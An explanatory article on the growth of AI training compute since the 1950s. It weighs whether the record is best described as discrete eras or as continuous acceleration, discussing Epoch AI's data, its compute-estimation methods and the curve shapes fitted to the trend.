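# Discrete eras or continuous acceleration in the history of AI training compute

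## What training compute is and how its history came to be divided into eras

Training an AI model means running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes in the model's final training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

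Training compute has grown for about as long as learning machines have existed. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues fitted a trend line to early systems that begins at roughly 30,000 FLOP in 1952. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second figure is about 22 orders of magnitude larger than the first, where an order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten.

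Training compute grew slowly until about 2010 and has grown much faster since. Most published accounts divide this history into eras, each with a start date and a steady growth rate. The alternative is that it has been a single process whose growth rate has gradually increased throughout.

### What the number counts

FLOP is a number of operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. *Estimation*, a page of Epoch AI's database documentation, calculates the first from the second for OpenAI's image model iGPT-L. OpenAI reported that training the model took roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip, added up across many chips working at once. A V100 can do at most 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips ran at 30% of that speed. Over 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds each, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

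Older work often measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 many people take as the start of modern deep learning, took about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Any such figure depends on counting conventions. Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, and for old systems that used whole numbers it counts whole-number operations instead. It includes pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data, and records later fine-tuning separately. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's wider definition of a floating-point operation, "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Analysts of compute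 trends don't count assignments, which only store a number.

Training compute counts only the final run, mostly because of what researchers publish. Developers usually train a system several times to find good settings, and they try out smaller versions first. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), researchers rarely report the compute used for this work, so nobody can add it up. Training compute therefore understates the total compute used to develop a model, by an amount that may have changed over the decades.

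Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez gave the usual reason for counting operations per model, rather than the world's stock of chips, in a 2018 analysis that now forms part of OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Better algorithms and data also drive AI forward, but both are hard to measure, while compute is easy to quantify. Amodei and Hernandez thought the amount of compute used to train a single model was the compute figure most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

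### Growth on a logarithmic chart

On a chart with a linear scale, training compute looks flat until the last few years. If the bar for Grok 4 were one metre high, the bar for GPT-4, from 2023, would be about four centimetres high. The bar for GPT-3, from 2020, would be a little over half a millimetre high, and AlexNet's would be about a nanometre.

Analysts plot training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the amount by ten. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. A sudden change in the growth rate puts a corner in the line, a sudden change in the amount of compute makes it jump, and a rate that rises a little every year curves it upwards. The argument over eras is about which of these shapes the data points form.

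Three common measures of the steepness are the growth factor per year, the OOM gained per year, and the doubling time. For example, growth of 5x a year is 0.7 OOM a year, because the base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70. A doubling is 0.30 OOM, so at this rate it takes 0.43 of a year, or about 5.2 months. The table gives the same conversions for some other rates from this literature.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | OOM per year | Time to grow tenfold |
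|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4x | 0.15 | 6.6 years |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | 20 months |
| 5.2 months | 5x | 0.70 | 17 months |
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | 1.06 | 11 months |

Small differences in annual growth rates compound into large differences in compute. Over ten years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by about a million, while 5x a year multiplies it by nearly ten million.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, also gives 5x as the current growth rate for frontier language models (the largest of their time), measured since 2020. Its list of key findings gives the rate a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

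The result is similar for a broader group of models. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it qualifies on citations, state-of-the-art results, historical importance or wide use, and a straight line fitted to 428 notable models since 2010 rises by 4.7x a year. But a straight-line fit gives a single rate whatever the points look like, even if the rate had been climbing slowly the whole time, so the 4.7x figure can't show whether there were separate eras.

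### From one trend to three eras

Amodei and Hernandez had 15 systems to work with in 2018. They found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program of 2017. (The two figures agree: 300,000 is a little over 18 doublings, and 18 doublings at 3.4 months each take about five years.)

They already spoke of "four distinct eras", though they meant something different by it from what later authors meant. Their eras were stages in how people used hardware:

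- Before 2012, few researchers trained on graphics processors (GPUs) at all.
- From 2012 to 2014, most of the results they looked at used between one and eight GPUs.
- From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and gained little from adding more.
- In 2016 and 2017, new training methods and specialised chips raised that limit a good deal.

Amodei and Hernandez drew one trend with one growth rate through the last three of these stages. So a real and datable change in technique doesn't necessarily change the growth rate, and may instead be what kept it constant.

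A 2019 addendum by Girish Sastry and others at OpenAI introduced eras defined by different growth rates. They added ten older papers, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network that they date to 1959, and saw two eras. Until 2012, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about that often. After 2012, compute doubled every 3.4 months. They also looked for effects of the "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm and funding for AI fell sharply, and found that these had made little difference to compute.

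In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth in training compute had stalled soon after the 2018 analysis came out. He pointed out that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero three years earlier.

Sevilla and colleagues then collected 123 systems, several times as many as anyone before them, and proposed three eras. In the Pre Deep Learning Era, up to 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months. In the Deep Learning Era, it doubled about every six months, much slower than OpenAI's figure. The Large-Scale Era began in late 2015, when companies started to train a few models with far more compute than other models of the time. It overlaps with the Deep Learning Era, because ordinary models continued on the earlier trend while the largest models followed a separate trend at higher levels of compute.

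"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" offers its three eras "tentatively" and expresses little confidence in the distinction between large-scale and regular models. Epoch AI's summary calls the division into three eras one of the paper's more speculative contributions, though the title is probably better known than these caveats.

Epoch AI now maintains the dataset, which has grown to more than 3,500 models. Its 2024 update, *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, has 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. Epoch AI recommends the single rate in the title as the best summary of recent years. It also tested curves with a break and a curve that accelerates continuously. For notable models as a whole, none of these clearly outperformed a constant growth rate, but Epoch AI wrote that it could not rule out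 an acceleration.

Near the end of the 2024 update, Epoch AI remarks that the large difference between growth before and after 2010 "suggests the possibility of smoothly accelerating growth over time". The update's tests covered only models from 2010 onwards, and Epoch AI left for future work the question of whether one smooth curve could fit the whole period since the 1950s.

The version with two growth rates has become the standard short account. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), written for general readers, reports that training compute doubled about every two years from 1950 to 2010 and has doubled about every six months since.

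### Corners or a bend

In the era description, compute grows at one rate for years or decades until something, perhaps a new kind of chip or a new willingness to spend, changes that rate. Under smooth acceleration, compute grows slightly faster each year than the year before, so growth rates in two distant decades differ greatly without any abrupt change between them.

Discrete eras and continuous acceleration are hard to tell apart. Suppose the growth rate of training compute rose steadily from 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year in 1950 to 0.7 in 2025, with no special change in 2010. Straight lines fitted to the data before and after 2010 would still have slopes of 0.34 and 0.64 OOM a year, which would look like two eras. Finding different rates on either side of a date is therefore weak evidence that the date matters. A change in slope too abrupt for a smooth curve would be stronger evidence,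 but it would be hard to detect with only a few dozen scattered points from before 2010.

The choice between eras and continuous acceleration matters most for forecasting. If the history consists of eras, growth will next change at a particular time, presumably for a particular reason, so it is sensible to extend the current trend and watch for anything that might change it. If growth has been accelerating continuously, it is already changing, and a forecast that assumes today's growth rate will be too low by a little more each year.

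The size of the underestimate depends on how far ahead one forecasts. In the imaginary example, the growth rate rises by 0.008 OOM per year each year. A straight line extended from today would be too low by a factor of about 1.3 after five years, which is less than the error in many individual compute estimates. The factor would be 2.5 after ten years and 40 after twenty. Missing a break leads to large errors much sooner. If growth went from doubling every two years to doubling every six months, as is usually said to have happened around 2010, a forecaster who hadn't noticed would be too low by a factor of nearly 200 within five years. The possibility of a sudden break therefore matters much more for short-range forecasts than a gentle acceleration does.

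Growth can also slow at a break between eras. Amodei and Hernandez expected in 2018 that cost would eventually limit how many chips a developer could use at once, and that physics would limit how efficient each chip could become. A history divided into eras can include a slowdown as another era with a lower growth rate. Forecasters who instead use a curve whose growth rate only rises have to decide separately when the curve no longer applies.

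## The data: which models are counted and how their compute is estimated

To chart training compute, researchers must decide which models are important enough to include and estimate how many operations each model's training took. Most analyses published since 2022 rely on Epoch AI's database for both.

### Which models qualify

The database includes a model only if it learns from data, was actually trained, and is reliably documented to have existed. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, gives two early examples. The database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator because it was one of the first neural learning machines, even though it has no paper of its own. It excludes a historically significant theoretical work on the same kind of system because that work describes no trained model.

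Trend analyses mostly use the notable models, which must meet stricter criteria. Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, made an important advance on the state of the art, or was used in a notable setting. For papers from 2020 onwards, which were too new for these criteria, they used their own judgement. Epoch AI has since raised the citation threshold to 5,000, and it also counts a model as notable if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.

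The cost test could make growth in training compute look faster than it was, because it favours large models only in recent years. Training cost is largely compute multiplied by its price, so some recent models qualify because they used a lot of compute. Models from the 1980s had to qualify through their ideas or results, however little compute they used.

### Estimating the compute

Some developers publish the training compute of their models. For the rest, analysts have two main ways to estimate it, and they prefer to count the operations.

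When a neural network processes an example, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each connection, or two FLOP. In training it then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six FLOP per connection for each example. In most language models the number of connections is about the number of parameters, and the examples are tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives a simple rule:

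training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other method, which produced the iGPT-L figure, multiplies the chips' top speed by the time they ran and by their utilisation, the share of that speed they reached. Epoch AI's *Records*, another page of the documentation, applies both methods to Meta's Llama 2-70B. The model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours on A100s, each of which can do 312 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the second method gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% less.

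The two methods don't always agree this closely, mostly because utilisation is hard to guess. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites rates of 25% for GPT-3 and 39% for Google's GShard, and up to 75% in tests on single chips. For the few models where both methods could be used, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

Sevilla and colleagues assumed that most of their compute estimates were right to within a factor of two. To account for this error, they refitted each trend to 1,000 random resamples of the data, multiplying every estimate in each resample by a random number between ½ and 2.

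Random errors of this size add noise to a trend but are unlikely to change its shape. Models released around the same time already differ by much more than a factor of two. A straight line through the 79 models from 2016 to 2022 accounts for only a third of the variation in their compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. An error that grew steadily in one direction would be more serious, and utilisation could cause one. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by about 1.1x a year among 22 frontier models with known rates, which estimates that assume a fixed rate would miss. But this is small compared with compute growth of 4x or 5x a year.

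Compute estimates for many recent models are uncertain by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI labels each record "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of about 30). It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the figure depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time.

### The thin record before 2010

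The 2022 paper includes 19 models from 1952 to 2009, or about one every three years, and 98 from 2010 to early 2022, or about eight a year. The 333 models in Epoch AI's 2024 update average about 23 a year.

Epoch AI reported that its whole database held 3,731 models in late November 2026, of which 1,429 had a figure for training compute and 1,128 counted as notable. Very few of the models added over time date from the early decades. In June 2026 the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. Epoch AI took the early ones mainly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. It calls its coverage of language and vision models fair for 2010 to 2018 and most thorough from 2018 on.

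Analysts have placed breaks in the trend at around 2010 and around 2018, when the database's coverage also changes. The overlap may not be a problem, since interest in the field grew as the field itself did. But a break fitted at either date could reflect a change in which models the database includes.

Small models from the early decades are the most likely to be missing. Sevilla and colleagues note that little-cited papers tend to describe experiments that used little compute, and that these papers are easier to find if they are recent. If the dataset includes only the more ambitious early systems, the early data points are too high. If this bias faded before 2010, growth before then looks slower than it was, which exaggerates the change around 2010. If it faded later, as the number of papers grew rapidly, it hides part of that change.

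### The series that analysts fit

Even with a perfect database, analysts would have to choose which models to draw a line through. They have mainly used five series.

| Series | Models included | What its growth measures |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | Every model that passes the notability test | Compute of a typical well-known model |
| Record-setters | Models with more compute than any earlier one | The largest training run so far |
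| Near-record models | Models with at least 10% of the previous record's compute | Runs on roughly the scale of the largest |
| Running top ten | Models among the ten largest when released | The leading group as a whole |
| Language models | Notable language models since June 2017 | One branch of AI |

The series of all notable models has the most data, but it mixes companies' flagship models with small university projects, so its average can change with the mix even if nobody trains a larger model. The near-record series comes from *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a Georgetown University policy brief. Lohn notes that the trend for all models is hard to test because that requires a dataset representative of all models.

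Record-setting models avoid that problem, but there are few of them. Sevilla and colleagues found only 26 in seventy years, after leaving out two AlphaGo systems, and they caution against fitting trends to so few. One unusually large project can set a record that few models beat for years. Lohn's 10% rule includes more models, but a single outlier still raises the threshold for all later ones.

In a running top ten, an outlier takes up only one of ten places. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, also prefer this series because adding hundreds of small models to the database doesn't change the top ten, whereas it would change a series defined by distance from the average. Ten is a convention, and Epoch AI flags only the top five as frontier models in its records, but the choice makes little difference to the estimated growth rate. Epoch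 AI found growth of between 5.1x and 5.5x a year for every cut-off from 5 to 20.

The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year up to May 2024, compared with 4.1x a year for all notable models since 2010. Epoch AI starts the language model series with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models. Part of this growth was catching up, since language models started well below the largest systems of the time.

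### The Z-score rule

The Large-Scale Era in the 2022 paper depends on a sixth way of choosing models. Sevilla and colleagues gave each model a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of its compute lies above or below the average for models published at about the same time (within 1.5 years in one part of the paper, and 2 years in another). They dropped models with scores below −2, which removed five of the 123, often from unusual domains such as poker. They classed models from 2016 on with scores above 0.76 as large-scale.

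Sevilla and colleagues first decided from the chart which models stood apart, then picked these thresholds to reproduce their choice. They disclosed this and named 13 models that could reasonably be classified either way. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 raises the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 but barely changes the slopes.

A threshold of 0.76 standard deviations is also not very demanding. In a normal distribution, about 22% of values lie at least that far above the average. In the 2022 paper, 19 of the 79 models from 2016 onwards (24%) count as large-scale. About as many would pass the threshold if all the models came from a single population, so models above it are not evidence for a new era. Sevilla and colleagues could also point to the unusual budgets of these projects, which is a better argument.

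In 2024 Epoch AI replaced the rule with the running top ten, which it considers simpler and less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models.

### Undisclosed compute

Data is now missing for recent models too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Neither of the two main methods for estimating compute works without these figures.

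Epoch AI then estimates a model's undisclosed compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute on that curve that matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

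Benchmark-based estimates also become more biased over time. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of newer ones. For that reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its benchmark scores. It also gives no figure for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which score higher for their training compute because they use extra compute when answering.

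A model without a compute estimate can't enter the running top ten, so a smaller model takes its place. Secrecy about the largest models can therefore make growth appear to slow in the last few years of the chart.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shows how widely estimates of one model's training compute can differ. Epoch AI estimated it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from benchmarks. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 30% utilisation the run would have used between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range entirely above the benchmark estimate.

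### Final runs and the case of GPT-5

Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, with a median of 2.2. For example, about 63% of the compute used to develop BLOOM, an open language model, went to smaller versions.

If the ratio of development compute to final-run compute stays the same, counting only final runs lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. If the ratio rose from 1.2 to 4 over five years, the final-run series would understate the growth of development compute by about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. The ratio may well have risen recently. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments.

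GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest case in which the compute of the final run is misleading. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the news publication Transformer. But it probably used less than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

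The explanation is post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after pretraining. Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason that made extra post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could then reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Scaling up post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more data, experiments and time. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it used a smaller model.

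The figure for final-run training compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, but OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing at about 5x a year. Tracking only the best models would therefore have shown a marked slowdown that was absent among the largest ones.

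Post-training also makes training compute harder to define. In its guide to the records, Epoch AI defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, but its estimation guide puts fine-tuning in a separate column. The difference hardly mattered when post-training was 1% of the total. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Developers can also train a small model on text that a larger one has written, and there is no settled rule on whether the larger model's training should count towards the smaller one's total.

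## The curves that have been proposed

After estimating the training compute of a set of models, analysts must choose what shape of trend to look for. The table lists eight shapes that researchers have fitted to training compute or to comparable long records. C is training compute, t is time in years, and log is the base-10 logarithm, so slopes are in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters | Growth rate over time |
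|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | log C = a + g·t | 2 | Constant at g |
| Kinked exponential | log C = a + g₁·t up to the break point s, then a + g₁·s + g₂·(t − s) | 4 | g₁, then g₂ |
| Discontinuous exponential | The same, with a jump J added after s | 5 | g₁, then g₂ |
| Two parallel trends | log C = a₁ + g₁·t for ordinary models and a₂ + g₂·t for large-scale ones | 4, plus a rule for sorting the models | Constant within each group |
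| Quadratic | log C = a + b·t + c·t² | 3 | b + 2c·t, which rises by the same amount each year |
| Double exponential | log C = a + b·e^(h·t) | 3 | b·h·e^(h·t), which rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | C = K/(T − t)^p | 3 | p/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T |
| Sum of two exponentials | C = A₁·10^(g₁·t) + A₂·10^(g₂·t) | 4 | Moves from g₁ to g₂ and stays there |

The parameters are the quantities an analyst adjusts to make the curve fit. Real models scatter around any curve, and describing the scatter takes at least one more. (The hyperbola's rate p/(T − t) is in natural-logarithm units. Multiplying it by 0.434 converts it to OOM a year.)

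### Straight lines and breaks

The simple exponential is a limiting case of nearly all the others. A kinked exponential with equal slopes is a simple exponential, and so is a quadratic with c = 0. A hyperbola approaches a simple exponential as T moves far into the future and p grows in proportion, because its growth rate, p/(T − t), then hardly changes from year to year.

In a kinked exponential the break point is a parameter, though analysts often pick it from a history book or by looking at the chart. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, set it with the fitting procedure to avoid bias from human judgement. They fitted four of the shapes in the table to six records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They also objected to kinks in general, because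 if an analyst allows two trends, nothing in the formula rules out a third, so a kinked curve can't be used to predict when growth will change next.

A discontinuous exponential also allows a jump in level. Anyone who fits separate lines to two periods is fitting this kind of curve, even if unintentionally. Sevilla and colleagues did this with their whole dataset. Their line for 1952 to 2009 ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and their line for 2010 to 2022 starts at about 10¹⁵, five times higher. But they saw no noticeable discontinuity in the data at that point, so the gap probably comes from fitting the two periods separately.

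Allowing a jump between the earlier and later lines lowers the later growth rate, because the jump accounts for some of the increase in compute. A line that reaches 6 × 10²² FLOP in 2022 has a slope of 0.65 orders of magnitude a year (4.4x) if it starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP in 2010, and 0.71 (5.1x) if it has to start where the earlier line ends.

Another proposal is two parallel trends, which describe two populations of models rather than one trend that changes. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.6 OOM a year to ordinary models from 2016 to 2022 and 0.3 to large-scale ones. The trends are only loosely parallel, since the large-scale line starts about 1,300 times above the ordinary one and ends 30 times above it. Sevilla and colleagues thought noise might explain the slower growth of large-scale models.

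A change in the mix of models can shift the overall trend by itself. Suppose large-scale models use 100 times the compute of ordinary ones, and their share of the dataset rises from zero to a quarter. The average of log C then rises by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold in compute. An analyst fitting one curve to all the models would see a jump, or a period of faster growth if the mix changed gradually.

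### Curves that keep accelerating

The growth rates of the quadratic, the double exponential and the hyperbola all rise continuously, but the curves differ in how that rise depends on the compute already reached.

A hyperbola arises when each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the equation as dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where y is the growing quantity. When B is zero, growth is exponential. For any B above zero, the solution is a hyperbola with p = 1/B, and y becomes infinite at a finite date. The doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero.

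In a double exponential, each tenfold increase in the quantity adds a fixed amount to its growth rate. This feedback is weaker than in a hyperbola, and the curve stays finite at every date. Kurzweil (2005), in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, preferred the double exponential for the growth of knowledge, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite resources and because he thought it matched past trends.

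Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why analysts often overlook this middle case. Recent models of AI improving itself use an equation like Roodman's, in which growth is either exponential or slower, or else reaches infinity in finite time. No setting of the equation produces a double exponential. Epoch AI's 2024 update compared four candidate curves, and the hyperbola was the only one that accelerated smoothly, so a poor score for it there is weak evidence against gentler acceleration.

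The quadratic's growth rate depends only on the date, with no such mechanism to explain it. The curve's main attraction is that it is the simplest way to bend a straight line.

Ord points out that any model may hold for only a limited period. Biologists, for example, use exponential growth to model the early stages of a population, although this model eventually fails. Similarly, a hyperbola could describe a few decades accurately, even though it reaches infinity, before a different curve fits better.

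Researchers have fitted hyperbolas, which become infinite at a finite date, to both world population and economic output. Roodman reports that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to 2,000 years of population estimates and got an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, found that world output followed a hyperbola from about the year 1000 to 1955, then moved onto a slower path. The hyperbola would have become infinite in 1972.

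Nielsen also warns that the formula for a hyperbola contains no moment of take-off, though people look for one because the curve seems to join a slow part to a fast part. This warning applies directly to training compute.

### One example through three points

A calculation from three rough anchor points illustrates the differences, though it is not a fit to the data. The points come from the lines that Sevilla and colleagues fitted: 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952, 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010 and 6 × 10²² in 2022.

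A simple exponential can't pass through all three anchors. The line joining the first and last has a slope of 0.26 OOM a year and reaches about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2010, which is about 200,000 times too high. The other curves in the next table pass through every anchor.

| Curve | Growth per year in 1952 | In 2010 | In 2022 | Compute in 1980 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked exponential, break in 2010 | 1.5x | 1.5x, then 5.1x | 5.1x | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
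| Quadratic | 0.5x (falling) | 4.1x | 6.3x | 600 |
| Double exponential | 1.07x | 3.3x | 8.7x | 1.7 × 10⁶ |
| Hyperbola | 1.2x | 2.5x | 28x | 3.5 × 10⁷ |

The curve with a kink in 2010 is the easiest to check. Training compute rises by 9.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) from 1952 to 2010, or 0.17 OOM a year, and by 8.5 OOM from 2010 to 2022, or 0.71 OOM a year.

The quadratic implausibly has compute falling from 30,000 FLOP in 1952 to about 100 FLOP in 1970, and not returning to 30,000 until about 1988. This happens because a quadratic's growth rate halfway through any period equals its average over that period. The rate must therefore be 0.17 in 1981 and 0.71 in 2016, a rise of about 0.015 a year. At that pace, growth would have been zero in 1970 and negative before then. If the anchors are roughly right, the growth rate can't have climbed evenly since the 1950s, and most of the increase must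 have come late.

The double exponential can bend upward later. Its growth rate doubles every 14 years, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.05 OOM a year to that rate. But the later bend requires an implausibly slow start, with compute growing by 7% a year in 1952.

For the hyperbola, p is about 15 and T falls in mid-2026. The feedback is very weak, since each tenfold increase in compute raises the growth rate by only 17%. Roodman's preferred estimate for the world economy is B = 0.55, which means a tenfold larger economy grows about 3.5 times as fast. But training compute has risen by 18 orders of magnitude since 1952, so the hyperbola's growth rate has risen by a factor of about 17. By 2022 its doubling time is two and a half months.

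That date has already passed, and the curve had failed well before then. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the hyperbola was at about 6 × 10³² FLOP, a million times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run in its list of key findings. The gap would be even larger for a typical notable model, which is what the anchors describe, because Grok 4 was far larger than that.

This rules out only one hyperbola, and the result depends heavily on the middle anchor. Changing the 2010 value fivefold, to the 10¹⁵ FLOP where the later fitted line starts, makes the curve reach infinity two years later, in mid-2028. It also halves the growth rate in 2022, to 14x a year. Individual models from around 2010 differ by more than a factor of five. Even the revised curve overestimates Grok 4's training compute by a factor of about 80.

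### A smooth transition is not endless acceleration

The absence of a sharp break in 2010 would not imply that growth has been accelerating all along, though people who doubt the break often conclude that it has. The sum of two exponentials illustrates the difference between the two claims.

If two processes grow at the kink's two slopes, 0.17 and 0.71 OOM a year, and are equal in 2010 at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, the slower one makes up nearly all of their total in 1990 and the faster one nearly all of it in 2020. The total's growth rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each process's share, so it rises smoothly from 0.17 towards 0.71 and never goes above that.

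The length of the change depends on the gap between the slopes. The second process gains on the first by 0.54 OOM a year. For its share to go from 10% to 90%, the ratio of the second to the first has to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, or 1.91 OOM. That takes about 3.6 years, from early 2008 to late 2011. After that, growth is practically steady again.

The curve therefore describes two eras without having a break point. It is almost impossible to distinguish from a kink, because even in 2010, where the two curves are furthest apart, the sum is exactly twice as high, which is within the usual error of a compute estimate. Sevilla and colleagues also had only seven models from 2010 and 2011 combined, so their data can't show whether growth changed in an instant or over three or four years. The difference is unimportant for most purposes, but it is important to know whether growth kept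 accelerating after 2012, and the later data provide evidence on that.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, models the history of world output with a more flexible curve, which combines two exponentials x and y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). With a = 1 this is the plain sum. As a increases, the transition gets sharper, and at infinity the result is the larger of the two exponentials, which makes a kink. Values between 0 and 1 make the transition more gradual than in the plain sum.

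Hanson's results show how a slow transition can look like an extra era. With a plain sum of exponentials, he needed four terms to fit two million years of output. Two matched hunting and farming and one matched modern industry, but the remaining one, with a doubling time of 58 years, was hard to interpret. It seemed to be needed only because a plain sum couldn't change slowly enough between farming and industry. Once he let the speed of each transition vary, three terms fitted slightly better than four had, with the same number of parameters. An analyst of training compute who allows only abrupt changes could likewise find a short middle era where there was one gradual change.

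Hanson estimated a = 0.094 for industry. With that value and the slopes from the compute example, the change in growth rate would take about 38 years instead of 3.6. Someone in the middle of such a transition would see growth speed up every year and might well fit a hyperbola to it. They would learn that the acceleration was temporary only when the growth rate levelled off.

The sum of the two terms is better treated as a convenient way to draw a smooth change in growth rate than as a description of two real processes, such as an old kind of AI research and a new one growing inside it. Reading the terms as real processes makes some sense for world output, which is a total that a new sector adds to, but each training compute figure belongs to a single model. The faster term in the compute example, traced backwards, is also less than one operation before about 1990, so it can't have been growing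 at that rate since the 1950s.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a series of eras can add up to endless acceleration. Roodman notes that if each new mode in Hanson's account arrived sooner and grew faster than the last, growth would reach a singularity even though each mode was exponential. With only two or three eras on record, it's hard to tell the start of such a series from a couple of unrelated changes.

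### Why agreement about the past settles so little

The three anchors can count as evidence against a simple exponential, which has only two parameters. They can't distinguish between the other curves, because a curve with three adjustable parameters can usually be made to pass through any three points, and the kinked curve passes through them because its break point was set at the middle anchor in advance. The anchors are also the ends of straight lines that Sevilla and colleagues fitted on either side of 2010, so their values already depend on the assumption of a break there.

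Only the models in between can provide the evidence to choose among the four curves. In 1980 the curves range from 600 FLOP to 1.7 billion FLOP, so even a handful of reliable estimates from around then would eliminate some of them. After 2010 the curves are much closer together. In 2016 the highest is only about 20 times the lowest, while the lines for ordinary and large-scale models differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Scatter that large can easily hide the difference between a straight line and a bend.

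The curves diverge quickly after the last anchor because their slopes there differ. Extended to 2030, the kinked curve reaches about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the quadratic 5 × 10²⁹ and the double exponential 10³², while the hyperbola reaches infinity before then. These forecasts depend mostly on each curve's slope at the very end, which a fit determines much less precisely than the curve's level where there are many data points.

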